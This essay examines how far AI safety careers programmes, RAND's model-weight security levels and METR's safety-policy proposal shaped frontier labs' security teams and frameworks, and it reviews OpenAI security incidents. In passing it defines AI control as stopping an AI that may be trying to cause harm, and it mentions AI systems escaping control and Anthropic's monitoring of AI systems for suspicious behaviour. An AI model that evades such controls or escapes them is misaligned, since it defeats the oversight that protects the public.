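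The labs now give AI models some of the work that they would once have hired people to do. In its application security advert, Anthropic says that Claude drives its code analysis, drafts fixes and does the initial sorting of bug reports, while engineers handle the cases that need judgement. OpenAI wants its new agents to do most repeatable security testing. Clinton's remark in 2025 that Anthropic was losing interest in entry-level staff seems to fit both adverts. The labs are automating the routine tasks from which beginners might once have learned the trade, and the people they still advertise for need to have learned it already, usually at another employer.

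## What careers programmes report about placing people in lab security

Since the labs mostly want people who have already learned security elsewhere, a careers programme can help either by starting newcomers on several years of training or by finding qualified people and interesting them in AI. Programmes linked to the AI safety community have tried both since 2019. The two that publish the most figures, 80,000 Hours and a research fellowship called MATS, don't separate security jobs from other work, so their figures only give bounds on how many people they placed on lab security teams.

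### Advice, job listings and headhunting

In their 2019 appeal, Zabel and Muehlhauser invited readers interested in security jobs to fill in a sign-up form, and 80,000 Hours staff would contact anyone who seemed to suit an opening. There seems to be no public count of how many people signed up or found work this way.

80,000 Hours later published a full career review of information security, written by Jarrah Bloomfield with contributions from Ladish. Bloomfield thanked Wim van der Schoot for his comments, a second sign of van der Schoot's involvement in the community, though van der Schoot may already have been working at Anthropic by then.

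Bloomfield wrote partly for complete beginners. He suggested they test their interest with free hacking exercises, or by building and securing a web server. They could then take a computing degree, or start on an IT help desk and move into security from there. He advised spending the first few years somewhere with good security and experienced colleagues, such as a technology company, a bank, a security consultancy or a specialist government agency, before looking for an organisation doing important work. Zabel and Muehlhauser had recommended much the same route.

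80,000 Hours also advises people individually. Its review of 2023 to mid-2025 reported 5,362 advising calls from 2020 to 2024, across all the careers it covers. In 2024 it received 9,444 applications and held 1,317 calls, about one for every seven applications. Applicants strong enough to get a call might well have found a good job without it.

80,000 Hours published 5,498 vacancies on its job board in 2024. It knows of 142 people who found an opportunity there that year, and thinks the true number could be up to three times as high because many people report late or never. These opportunities include volunteer projects and grants as well as jobs, and there is no separate figure for security.

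Job boards also do little to help a famous employer recruit. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board, which takes most of its listings from 80,000 Hours and the similar organisation Probably Good, has advertised a senior software security engineer post at Anthropic for $320,000 to $405,000 a year. A qualified engineer who wanted that job could have found it on Anthropic's own website.

80,000 Hours' headhunting service has the best evidence that it made a difference. It gives employers lists of promising candidates, and counts a success only when the search seems to have affected who took the job. In 15 cases it described, the employer hadn't been considering the person, and the person hadn't applied by any other route. That is a fairly demanding test, although these people might otherwise have taken equally useful jobs elsewhere.

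By that standard, 80,000 Hours knew of 24 placements from 491 searches since 2023, or about one in twenty. The searches covered jobs across AI safety and governance, including some in biosecurity, so only a few of the 24 can have been in lab security. Even if Anthropic had hired all 24 for its security team, they would be a tenth of the roughly 240 people RAND's benchmark implies for a company its size.

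80,000 Hours paused the service in January 2021, because early data suggested that advising was more cost-effective, and restarted it in 2023. The service was therefore not running in 2022, when it might have mattered most, because Ladish was then looking for people to join Anthropic's security team.

### From MATS fellows to lab security jobs

MATS, which now stands for Machine Alignment, Transparency & Security, pairs aspiring AI safety researchers with experienced mentors for about three months. It says it has supported more than 500 researchers and that its mentors have come from RAND as well as the labs. MATS's *Ross Matican & Mike McCormick (Halcyon Futures)* describes a group of projects that includes work on securing model weights.

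MATS reports that about 80 per cent of alumni who finished before 2025 work in "AI safety/security". The figure combines the two fields, so the programme may have trained hundreds of security specialists or almost none.

An older survey has more usable numbers. In 2024 MATS asked alumni of its first four programmes, which ran from winter 2021–22 to summer 2023, what they were doing. The 72 who answered were 46 per cent of all alumni of those programmes, so the total was about 157. The table uses these figures to calculate the largest number who could have been in lab security.

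| Step | People | How the number is known |
|---|---|---|
| Alumni of the first four programmes | About 157 | 72 replies were 46 per cent |
| Answered the survey | 72 | Reported |
| Doing alignment or control work, in a job or independently | 56 | 78 per cent of replies |
| Working on AI capabilities | 1 | 1.4 per cent of replies |
| Doing anything else | 15 | Remainder |
| In a security job | Between 0 and 15 | Not reported separately |
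| In a security job at a frontier lab | Between 0 and 15 | Not reported separately |

Fifteen people would be about 6 per cent of a 240-person team. If the alumni who didn't answer were like those who did, the maximum would rise to about 33 people, or 14 per cent. Both figures assume that everyone in the remainder joined the same lab's security team. That is very unlikely, and the true number is probably close to zero. One alumnus in the remainder, for example, was a postdoctoral researcher on topics unrelated to alignment.

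The true figure could exceed this maximum, because someone on a lab's security team could have described their work as "control". AI control means keeping an AI system from doing harm even if it is trying to, and its methods overlap with those of security. But someone who manages laptops or investigates break-ins probably wouldn't choose that label.

One reader asked MATS what share of its alumni had gone to work at labs in any role. MATS replied that those on lab safety teams had generally chosen the alignment and control category, and that it was separately researching every alumnus's employer. Two alumni told MATS that they worked at Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, and another was about to join an alignment research team there. The fellowship can therefore lead to a frontier lab, but these three went there to do research.

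A newer survey, from the third quarter of 2025, had 123 replies, though MATS warns that it over-represents engaged and successful alumni. Asked how the fellowship had helped them, 32 people mentioned better research or technical skills, 30 a stronger CV and 21 a reference from their mentor. A reference from an alignment researcher would help most in getting another research job.

Selection probably explains part of the alumni's success too. About 2,200 people applied for the summer 2026 programme and around 120 received offers. Anyone who gets an offer already has good prospects, so even a complete list of alumni in lab security would overstate what the fellowship added.

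### Bootcamps for beginners, then for professionals

Several short courses have focused on security itself. Most of the early ones were for people who already cared about AI safety but knew little about security. In December 2024 Open Philanthropy recommended a $42,807 grant for a multi-week bootcamp for students, according to *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative* (2024) from Good Ventures, a foundation that funds many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Altruism Israel information security talent development* records another $139,228 for a pilot programme.

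AI Security Forum's *Cybersecurity Bootcamp for AI Security* describes a free course of two to six weeks that requires no security background. Each day, participants study a famous break-in and then build a defence that might have prevented it. For instance, they learn how the NotPetya malware spread in 2017 on the day about dividing up networks. The organisers hoped graduates would be able to judge proposed security designs and contribute to technical discussions. Those skills would help an AI safety researcher who works with security engineers, but wouldn't be enough to get a security engineering job.

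The AI Security Bootcamp first ran in London in August 2025. It lasted four weeks and taught AI safety researchers and engineers about cryptography, networks, the chips that run AI models, and attacks on the models. Good Ventures lists a grant of $223,134 to Conjecture, the AI company where the course's founder works, to train twenty people for four weeks, or about $11,000 per person. The grant was almost certainly for this course.

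For the second round, in Singapore in April 2026, the organisers changed the target audience to 10 to 12 experienced security professionals and cut the course to seven days, according to the AI Security Bootcamp. They scheduled it to overlap with Black Hat Asia, a large security conference. The curriculum included the RAND report on protecting model weights and advice on getting jobs at AI labs, in government and at research institutions. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board later listed a similar seven-day course for experienced professionals in Las Vegas, run by the training organisation BlueDot Impact.

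No placement figures seem to be public for any of these courses. The organisers of the Singapore course didn't mention what had happened to the London participants, who by then had had about half a year to find new jobs. Perhaps nobody had asked them, or it was too early to tell.

The number of places still limits how many people these programmes could have sent into lab security. If both rounds of the AI Security Bootcamp filled up, they trained about 32 people. All of them would make up 13 per cent of a 240-person team, and a course for working researchers was unlikely to send all its graduates to one employer. Clinton's book club also had a limited number of places.

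Heron AI Security, a security careers initiative, also works with experienced people. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Heron AI Security Fellowship* describes a four-month, mostly remote programme in which small teams research how to secure advanced AI. Fellows work 8 to 30 hours a week and receive $1,000 to $2,000 for each stage they complete. They need a strong background in cybersecurity or cryptography, but no experience with AI. The part-time hours let people try the field without leaving their jobs, which makes it easier to attract those who are already well paid.

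### Why the advice moved away from newcomers

The advice changed along with the audience. 80,000 Hours now tells readers that the work suits people with a security background much better than those without one, because they can learn the AI side far more easily than an outsider can learn security. Most of the AI knowledge they need is conceptual, and they can learn it on their own or at work. Learning to think like an attacker takes years of practice, and 80,000 Hours thinks the problems are too urgent to wait for AI specialists to do so.

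80,000 Hours suggests that beginners quickly become expert in one narrow subject, such as a way of checking what a computer chip is doing, or join a fellowship such as MATS. These routes mostly lead into research, and someone who took one would still lack the five or more years of engineering experience that labs ask for in many security job adverts.

The argument for recruiting professionals seems right for lab jobs. Clinton's retraining programme at Google took 18 months even with strong software engineers, and nobody could do the same for a philosophy graduate in four weeks.

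A mentor who had advised effective altruists on IT and security careers for several years gave a different reason not to retrain. Some of them had begun asking him how to become security specialists because of AI risk. He replied that organisations working on AI risk also needed people to run their cloud systems, networks and software, and that those people often did more for security than a specialist could. He thought an organisation with an IT team and one security expert would probably be safer than one with a security team and no other technical staff. He told people already building careers in infrastructure to stay in them.

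80,000 Hours and the mentor agree that the community shouldn't turn large numbers of newcomers into security specialists, but they differ slightly on who is scarce. 80,000 Hours emphasises experienced security professionals, while the mentor wanted good engineers who build systems that are easy to secure. The evidence from the labs fits both views, since DasSarma and OpenAI's reassigned engineers did security work without being specialists, and the labs also hired specialists.

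Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy) would like to see more of both. She says the scarcest people are mid-career security engineers from frontier labs, the largest cloud companies or national security, and people who have worked in depth on the systems and hardware that run AI. She also looks for people who can write and promote standards. Coefficient Giving offers money to people who need time to change careers, and is interested in paying for courses that teach security engineers about AI risk.

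So the community's funders and advisers now want largely the same people as the labs, which makes the funders' and advisers' contribution harder to detect. A programme that trains a student as a security engineer can reasonably claim some credit for the result, but a seven-day course for someone with ten years' experience can at most influence where they work next. Many people who take such a course are probably already thinking about a move to AI.

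### Does it matter whether a recruit cares about the mission?

If a lab would have hired someone just as competent anyway, a programme's contribution depends mostly on whether its candidate would do the job differently. Bloomfield thought a security worker who understood the employer's cause could do much more good than another hire. He argued that standard security advice is built around profits and regulations, and that an organisation trying to prevent a catastrophe needs different advice.

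One reader of his review found this surprising, and wrote that an organisation could surely hire an ordinary professional and explain what it was worried about. A practitioner replied that a company with altruistic goals had hired contractors to protect it from an attack that could ruin its mission, and had explained its motives clearly. The contractors still wrote the kind of policy that reassures customers, and warned staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. The practitioner added that many security professionals deliberately make no attempt to stop attacks by states, and ignore harm to anyone outside the company.

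A frontier lab differs a lot from the company in the example, though the example is believable. A lab's full-time staff learn what their employer fears most, while outside contractors bring standard methods to many clients. Labs also have commercial reasons to worry about states, and at least some of the security chiefs they hired had defended against state attackers before. A mission-minded recruit is probably a bigger advantage to a small charity than to OpenAI. Such a recruit could still matter at a lab when security slows research, because someone who thinks a theft could be catastrophic may argue harder for a measure that colleagues find annoying.

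### The flow into organisations outside the labs

People from these programmes had many other possible employers. 80,000 Hours recommends the labs, but lists them alongside government institutes, RAND, the security company Irregular (formerly Pattern Labs), Palisade Research and the SL5 Task Force, which is working on protections against the most capable states. It says that even non-profits and small companies can pay about as much as other security jobs, although frontier labs pay a lot. Some members of the community also object morally to working for a frontier lab in any role, and would prefer the other employers at almost any salary.

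No programme seems to have published a list of graduates who joined these organisations, so only a few individual cases are known. Ladish left Anthropic's security staff to run Palisade, whereas the pipeline is usually supposed to move people into the labs. MATS alumni helped to found Theorem, a company that uses mathematical proofs to check code written by AI. Chaver counts Theorem among the groups working on the security of such code. Theorem is the clearest known example of a fellowship leading to security work, but its founders created new jobs outside the labs instead of joining one.

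The people who run these organisations also have ties to the programmes. The AI Security Forum lists Dan Lahav, chief executive of Pattern Labs, and Sella Nevo, director of RAND's centre for AI and security, in the same group as Clinton and van der Schoot. These ties give participants an easy way to meet possible employers, but they aren't evidence that Lahav or Nevo came through any programme.

Chaver estimated the size of the whole field by counting people who had significantly advanced a short list of neglected security problems that bear on existential risk, such as protecting model weights, checking how others use their computing power and containing AI systems that escape control. She found about 120 people, many of them part time, equivalent to perhaps 40 to 60 full-time workers. Around 30 to 40 seem to have worked on protecting weights and algorithms from theft.

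Chaver calls her investigation "relatively shallow" and expects she missed some unpublished work. She counted people who make progress on unsolved problems, which excludes most of the engineers who handle a lab's day-to-day security. If RAND's staffing benchmark is a fair guide, Anthropic alone has about twice as many security staff as there are people in her entire field. The community could therefore have supplied a large share of the outside specialists without changing the make-up of a lab's team much.

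The work in these organisations is also different. Chaver says a research group such as RAND defines a problem and suggests solutions, a technical group develops something usable, and the labs then adopt it. She thinks the research groups are the most mature and could take on more people, while too few groups outside the labs build the technology. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board carries an advert for one of these technical jobs, at an organisation called Security Level 5. The recruit would design data centres that can withstand attacks by states, test them by attacking them, and work with labs and governments on standards.

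Other community-minded security people protect charities. Open Philanthropy's *Wavefront Security cybersecurity services* records a grant of $206,464 for subsidised help to non-profits. This work resembles the advisory job that Open Philanthropy couldn't fill in 2018. Someone who took such a job may have fully met the aims of the 2019 appeal without applying to a lab.

Some of these people may join labs later. Chaver says the technical groups need staff who understand how labs work, and anyone who has spent two years designing defences for a lab's data centres would be an attractive recruit. Counting them by last employer would then leave out the fellowship or bootcamp that first interested them in AI.

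## What published standards and company policies show about the community's influence

Even if the AI safety community supplied few of the people on labs' security teams, it could still have influenced those teams' goals. Since 2023 the three leading labs have published policies on how well they will protect their models, and two of the three use RAND's security levels. Policies are easier to trace than hiring decisions because they have dates, authors and footnotes. Citations, named contributors and stated reasons document influence, but similar wording alone does not, because two companies with the same problem may well reach the same answer independently.

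### Who was behind the RAND report

RAND's 2024 report on model weights had six authors. Five worked at RAND, and the sixth, Dan Lahav, ran the security firm Pattern Labs. The lead author, Sella Nevo, directs RAND's Meselson Center, which works on preventing large-scale catastrophes. The AI safety community has much the same aim, but RAND was advising the US government on defence decades before that community existed. Whether the report counts as the community's work therefore depends partly on whether RAND itself belongs to the community, or only some of the people who helped with the report.

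RAND thanks 18 experts by name, including Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher; Clinton and van der Schoot, who both had ties to effective altruism; Chris Inglis, a former deputy director of the NSA; Anne Neuberger, then a White House cybersecurity official; and Bolina from DeepMind. It separately thanks several people for editing, reviewing or strategic thinking, including Lennart Heim, who had written about AI security with Ladish in 2022, and Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, where Zabel and Muehlhauser worked when they published their 2019 appeal. A few documented relationships therefore connect the appeal to the report, although RAND doesn't specify what Karnofsky contributed.

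The funding is less informative. RAND attributes it to "gifts from RAND supporters" and does not name them.

RAND also interviewed 32 experts, and used the interviews as a primary source, particularly for its benchmarks and recommendations.

| Group | People interviewed |
|---|---|
| Senior security staff at frontier AI companies | 8 |
| Other senior staff at frontier AI companies | 6 |
| Government national-security staff specialising in information security | 6 |
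| Prominent security experts from industry | 6 |
| Independent AI experts who had worked at frontier organisations | 4 |
| Insider-threat experts | 2 |

Twenty-two of the 32 were security specialists of some kind. Most of the detail on how to stop an attacker probably came from them rather than from people who had spent years reading about AI risk. The community more plausibly influenced the choice of question, which was what it would take to protect a private company's model from a top-priority state operation. RAND noted that discussions of commercial companies often omit that threat.

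80,000 Hours then helped publicise RAND's report by interviewing Sella Nevo about it in August 2024 (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024, *Sella Nevo on who’s trying to steal frontier AI models*). The interview shows that the community took an interest in RAND's work, but it came too late to be evidence of where the idea originated.

### METR's proposal to tie security to capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, belongs to the AI safety community on almost any definition. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* credits METR with introducing the idea of a frontier safety policy in 2023 and counts twelve developers that have published one. Such a policy is basically an if-then commitment. The company decides in advance which protections, including protections against theft, it must have in place if a model can, for example, help a novice make a biological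 weapon.

This gave security teams an unusual reason to improve. Companies ordinarily protect an asset according to its value to them and the likelihood of an attack. Under METR's proposal, the required protection also increases with the harm a thief could do to others.

OpenAI writes in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, that its approach draws on "the proposal for Responsible Scaling Policies first introduced by METR". A footnote in Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) lists publications by METR, Anthropic, OpenAI and others as part of the discussion that informed the framework, but it doesn't show how much any one publication mattered.

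Anthropic published the first such policy in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) claims that this encouraged OpenAI and Google DeepMind to adopt broadly similar frameworks "within a few months". OpenAI's came in December 2023. Google DeepMind's came in May 2024, according to the commentary *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, eight months after Anthropic's. Anthropic has an obvious interest in claiming to have started a trend, and its rivals could have been responding to METR directly.

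RAND's final report came out after the first two frameworks and cites both, so it cannot have inspired them. OpenAI had already promised in its first framework to protect any model it rated as high or critical risk from theft. RAND had published an interim report in 2023, but the final report's main contribution seems to have been a shared vocabulary that later versions of the frameworks could use.

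### What Anthropic promised, and what it dropped

Anthropic's early policies grouped protections into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with ASL-3 for models more dangerous than those of 2023. Anthropic's policy page (2026) still lists the security controls the company planned for ASL-3 in October 2024. More than one person would have to approve access to model weights. Fake weights would help catch intruders, and specialists would sweep offices for listening devices. The company also planned to build an in-house team expert in defending against skilled, often state-backed attackers.

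That last item is the clearest published link between a safety policy and the kind of people a lab wanted. It is hard to tell whether the policy or the hiring came first, because Clinton had been in charge for about 18 months by then and the plan may describe the team he was already building.

The change log in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records several retreats. In October 2024 the company removed a commitment to protect ASL-2 models against distillation, in which someone copies a model's abilities by training another on its answers. In May 2025, the month it first activated ASL-3 protections, it stopped requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders. Previously it had exempted only highly sophisticated insiders whom a state had compromised.

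Although the timing looks convenient, Anthropic did give a reason. The main danger from ASL-3 models was that large numbers of people would get unrestricted help with weapons, and this was more likely to happen through a trick that defeated the model's safeguards than through theft. A company worried only about its trade secrets would hardly exclude sophisticated insiders, so reasoning about catastrophe probably produced a lower requirement here than commercial self-interest would have. Anthropic presumably still tries to stop such insiders, since it has advertised for investigators to catch them, but ASL-3 no longer requires it to.

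The biggest change came in February 2026. GovAI, an AI governance research organisation, writes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that under the old policy, Anthropic had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put the required protections in place before reaching the next capability level. The new policy separates what the company plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic argued that if a careful developer stopped alone, the least careful ones would set the pace.

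Anthropic supported this argument by quoting the RAND report's judgement that SL5 is "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national-security community. This is documented influence, but hardly the kind the report's supporters had hoped for, since the report was meant to raise labs' ambitions and also gave Anthropic a respectable reason to promise less.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which took effect in July 2026 and seems to be the latest, mentions SL4 twice, both times in recommendations to the industry. Anthropic thinks developers would probably need roughly that level of security for models that could replace the scarce experts needed to create new chemical or biological weapons, and for models that could automate AI research. Anthropic itself plans to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections, fund ambitious research on stopping the best-resourced attackers,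 and use AI to search records of its development work for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or AI systems. It had launched the research projects by April 2026.

The policy also includes two conditional promises to delay. If Anthropic has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay the model until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the catastrophic risk, or until it no longer has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own model until its protections are at least as good as theirs. Neither promise would apply if a competitor had such a model but could not make that argument.

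### Google's and OpenAI's frameworks

Google DeepMind (2025) added recommended security levels to its framework in the year after RAND's report came out. The current version, 3.1, states that the levels correspond to RAND's, which makes this the best-documented case of RAND influencing a lab's security goals.

Google uses RAND's goals and principles but not its benchmarks, which are lists of concrete measures. The benchmarks include RAND's staffing figures, so Google can aim for SL4 without accepting that a lab needs about 100 security staff to reach it.

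| Dangerous ability | Level Google recommends |
|---|---|
| Serious help with weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks or manipulation | SL2+ |
| Substantially accelerating AI development | SL3 |
| Fully automating the work of AI research teams | SL4 |

Google created SL2+, which supplements SL2 with measures against insiders and well-resourced criminals, such as a dedicated insider-risk team, background checks and round-the-clock incident response. The commentary on version 3.1 describes SL2+ as a stricter requirement for misuse than the previous one; Anthropic, by contrast, has loosened its requirements.

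Google may also accept lower security if its protections match those on similar models elsewhere, or if it judges that the benefits of releasing the weights outweigh the risks. It recommends SL4 only with the caveat that the whole field must adopt it. It accepts SL2+ for models that could greatly assist cyberattacks, partly because stronger security would slow innovation, even though it thinks states might want to steal these models.

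OpenAI's governance framework does not mention RAND. Its security section relies on ISO 27001 and SOC 2, widely used standards for companies that handle sensitive data, and the company wrote the document to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The framework describes encrypted weights, approval by several people, restricted outgoing connections and staff screening. These measures still resemble Anthropic's plans and RAND's advice, but security professionals recommended most of them long before anyone worried about model weights.

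OpenAI (2026) describes the company's *Preparedness Framework* as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks. Under the April 2025 version, OpenAI can adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable ones. It would have to announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that overall risk would not rise meaningfully.

The same framework requires extra security during development for any model with "Critical" capabilities, but a critic pointed out in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that OpenAI had not yet specified how it would respond. OpenAI expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. It was preparing another version in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*. On 1 September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that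 its model Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. The announcement still linked to the 2025 update, so the new version had probably not come out in time.

| Possible influence | Best evidence | Documented? |
|---|---|---|
| METR on OpenAI's overall approach | OpenAI credits METR's proposal | Yes |
| METR and Anthropic on Google | Google lists their publications in a footnote | Yes, but the extent is unclear |
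| RAND on Google's security levels | Google states that its levels follow RAND's | Yes |
| RAND on Anthropic's current policy | Anthropic uses SL4 and quotes RAND on SL5 | Yes |
| RAND on OpenAI's protection of weights | Similar controls, with no citation | No, only a resemblance |
| Anthropic on OpenAI's first framework | Anthropic's claim and the order of events | Weakly |
| The 2019 appeal on RAND | Shared concern about states, and Karnofsky's involvement | The people are, the influence is not |

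### Did setting goals matter more than supplying staff?

There is a decent case that the community influenced lab security by arguing that a start-up's model weights deserved protection from the world's best intelligence agencies, and that the public would suffer much of the harm from a theft. Zabel and Muehlhauser made that argument in 2019, when labs had little to sell. The labs could hire experienced security chiefs from Google, Amazon and Palantir, who already knew how to control access and catch intruders and did not need a careers programme to teach them.

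If this argument is right, the number of recruits is a misleading measure of the community's influence. A lab that decides to resist state attackers needs people who have done it before, and few of them are likely to have ties to the community. The community's success in setting that goal might therefore have reduced its own share of the security team.

Labs had plenty of reasons besides effective altruism to protect their models. RAND wrote that there had always been a commercial motive, and SecurityWeek called model weights "the new corporate crown jewels". In its 2026 report on research know-how, RAND mentions commercial and strategic advantages before dangerous capabilities. People outside effective altruism also knew that states steal technology. Chinese hackers targeted more than 100 US drone companies between 2011 and 2013, and Clinton's team at Google was defending against state-backed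 groups before he joined Anthropic. By 2024, at least one leading AI model, and arguably two, had leaked irreversibly.

OpenAI's governance framework is probably the best evidence for this reply. The company started from ordinary security standards and legal duties, and ended up with much the same controls as Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect, though, because OpenAI credits METR for part of its approach and its staff could read RAND's public report.

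Government pressure isn't fully independent of the community either. Anthropic says that voluntary policies such as its own helped inform early AI laws, and that California, New York and the European Union now require developers to publish frameworks. If Anthropic is right, some of the pressure on OpenAI came indirectly from METR's idea. But Anthropic is again judging its own influence, and lawmakers had other sources of advice.

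Commercial motives also explain why a lab would protect its weights, but they explain less well how much protection it would want. A company acting only for its shareholders would compare the cost of security with its own losses from a theft, and would have no financial reason to count harm to people who were neither its customers nor likely to sue. RAND made the related argument that outsiders should be able to scrutinise a lab's security plans, because the responsibility extends beyond the company's own finances.

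That gap between private and public losses was probably widest around 2019, when the labs were small. A company with hundreds of millions of users has far more to lose, and might now choose strong protection out of self-interest alone. The community's argument may therefore have mattered mostly because it led labs to start protecting themselves earlier.

The community clearly influenced what these companies wrote, but there is much less evidence that it persuaded them to pay for security they would not otherwise have bought. When protection against state attackers became expensive or threatened to slow a company down, Anthropic and Google weakened their commitments to it, making it a recommendation that depended partly on what others did.

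### What a fair estimate would need

The most useful evidence would be internal security plans and budgets from before and after September 2023. A security chief's request for fifty more engineers because of ASL-3 would be good evidence that the policy changed something, unless the same request was already in the previous year's plan, in which case it may only have been relabeled. None of the three labs seems to have published such documents.

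A comparison group would help too, ideally companies with equally valuable secrets but little contact with the AI safety community. Chip designers are one possibility, since states want their technology and a theft could cost the companies billions. If chip designers protected their designs against states as effectively as labs protect model weights, commercial motives would probably be enough to explain the labs' behaviour. The comparison would have to look at actual security rather than published policies, because a chip company has no reason to publish a policy about AI catastrophe.

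Any estimate of the community's influence would also depend on how credit is divided. Clinton advised RAND and ran Anthropic's security, so adding the community's influence on goals to its influence on staffing could count him twice. The report's other advisers also deserve some credit, and several came from government or industry.

The result would probably make more sense as a length of time than as a percentage. Suppose a lab reached SL3 in 2026 and would have reached it in 2028 without the community. The community would have contributed two years of better security, and their value would depend on whether anyone capable of beating the weaker defences tried to steal the model during that time.

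## What security incidents and staff warnings show about recruitment

If people from one background protected labs better than people from another, the labs that hired them should lose fewer secrets. This is hard to test because the public knows of only four reasonably well-described incidents, three of them at OpenAI. OpenAI's staff have also complained about its security for years, and their complaints are more useful than the incidents for understanding why a lab might be badly protected.

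### The 2023 intrusion and the memo to OpenAI's board

In early 2023 a hacker got into OpenAI's internal messaging systems and copied details from a forum where employees discussed the company's latest technology. The main account, The Star's *A hacker stole OpenAI secrets, raising fears that others could, too*, is a reprint of a July 2024 New York Times story that relied on two people familiar with the incident. They said the hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its AI, so the loss was research know-how, not model weights.

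OpenAI's executives told employees about the hack at a meeting in April 2023. They did not tell the public, because the hacker had taken no information about customers or partners. They also did not tell the FBI, because they thought the hacker was a private person and knew of no link to a foreign state. They may have been right, but the FBI could have helped them check.

After the breach, Leopold Aschenbrenner sent OpenAI's board a memo arguing that the company was doing too little to stop China and other foreign adversaries from stealing its secrets. He was a technical program manager working to prevent serious harm from future AI, not a member of the security team.

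OpenAI fired Aschenbrenner in spring 2024. He said the company told him it was for leaking other information, but argued that the real motive was political. *Security issues plague OpenAI as scrutiny increases* (Morris, 2024) cites a report that OpenAI fired him for allegedly leaking to journalists. A spokesperson told the Times that OpenAI appreciated the concerns he had raised, which "did not lead to his separation", but disagreed with many of his later claims about its work.

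Nobody seems to dispute that he warned the board, but the two sides disagree about why he lost his job and how accurately he described the company. The spokesperson did not specify which claims were wrong, so it is hard to judge from this exchange alone how weak OpenAI's defences were in 2023.

Matt Knight, who led OpenAI's security at the time, had come from a start-up he co-founded. He told the Times that OpenAI had started investing in security "years before ChatGPT". He also defended hiring talented people from abroad, but acknowledged that it brought some risks. US law does not let OpenAI reject applicants because of their nationality.

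### The recording device in the conference room

On 30 September 2026 OpenAI found an audio recorder in an executive conference room. Someone had hidden it in toilet paper and plugged it into the back of a television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI estimated that the recorder had been there since about 28 September, as Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Saudi Engineer Arrested For Allegedly Planting Recording Device*.

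On 9 October, the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had joined OpenAI in July 2025. Prosecutors charged him with intercepting or trying to intercept conversations, an offense that carries up to five years in prison. OpenAI fired him.

The charge is based on several pieces of evidence. In September, cameras showed Alfozan near the room about six times, although he had no authority to use it. OpenAI then installed a camera inside, which recorded him entering on 5 October and checking behind the television. That day its security staff found his unattended bag in another room, with his wallet, his identification and a second recorder. Someone had also used a chatbot account linked to his wife to ask how to build a continuous audio recorder. Together, this looks like strong evidence that he planted the device, but no court has tried the case.

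There is much less public evidence that he was spying for a government. Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that prosecutors wrote he might have wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. He was in regular contact with a member of the Saudi royal family who wanted to recruit him for an AI venture. AsiaOne adds that he used an internal AI tool to look for documents about OpenAI executives' visits to Saudi Arabia.

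The allegations have grown since his arrest. Prosecutors say he uploaded files to Dropbox and photographed confidential ones (Moon, *OpenAI employee who secretly recorded meetings allegedly affiliated with the Saudi government*, 2026). They also say investigators found dozens of recordings, many of which may contain trade secrets, and AI-generated transcripts that he had sorted by date and content (Focal News, *Prosecutors Seek to Jail Saudi Engineer Accused of Bugging OpenAI HQ*, 2026).

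On 24 November Judge Alex Tse agreed to release Alfozan on a $1 million bond. "There is no spy story that we're talking about right now," he said, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. The defence had argued that prosecutors admitted finding no new evidence that Alfozan was stealing trade secrets or acting as a Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defence wrongly assumed the investigation was over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The next day they asked the court to revoke his release, and a hearing was due on 3 December, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026). No outcome seems to be public yet.

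| Claim | Who makes it | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone hid a recorder in OpenAI's office | OpenAI and prosecutors | No known dispute |
| Alfozan planted it | OpenAI and prosecutors | Charge pending, no trial yet |
| He recorded dozens of meetings | Prosecutors | Allegation |
| He copied or photographed confidential files | Prosecutors | Allegation |
| He was acting for Saudi Arabia | Prosecutors raise it as a possibility | No charge |
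| He took weights, source code or customer data | Nobody, as far as is known | OpenAI said in October it had no sign of this |

According to the original account, OpenAI did fairly well after a bad start. The room had no camera, but the company found the device in about two days and used its own AI models to help trace it. The later allegations make OpenAI look worse, because dozens of meetings would hardly fit into two days in one room. If prosecutors are right, Alfozan had probably been recording for longer without anyone noticing.

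Dane Stuckey, formerly of Palantir, was most likely CISO at the time of the incident. Aristedes Mahairas, the FBI veteran who runs corporate security at OpenAI, may also have been in his role by then. If so, his FBI experience did not prevent the incident, though it could well have helped with the investigation.

### Years of complaints from OpenAI's staff

Reuters reported in November 2026, in a story AsiaOne published, that some employees had been raising security concerns since before ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Its five sources said staff had taken these concerns to top executives and the board. Some employees came to believe that management cared more about keeping up with Google and Anthropic than about security.

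A central complaint was that anyone with access to the main code repository could read about sensitive projects unrelated to their own work. The company kept much of its research documentation on GitHub, where it stores code, and on Slack, its messaging service. Employees argued that outsiders, including foreign governments, could obtain sensitive information fairly easily. The main repository's size and complexity may once have deterred thieves, but an AI agent can now search it for them.

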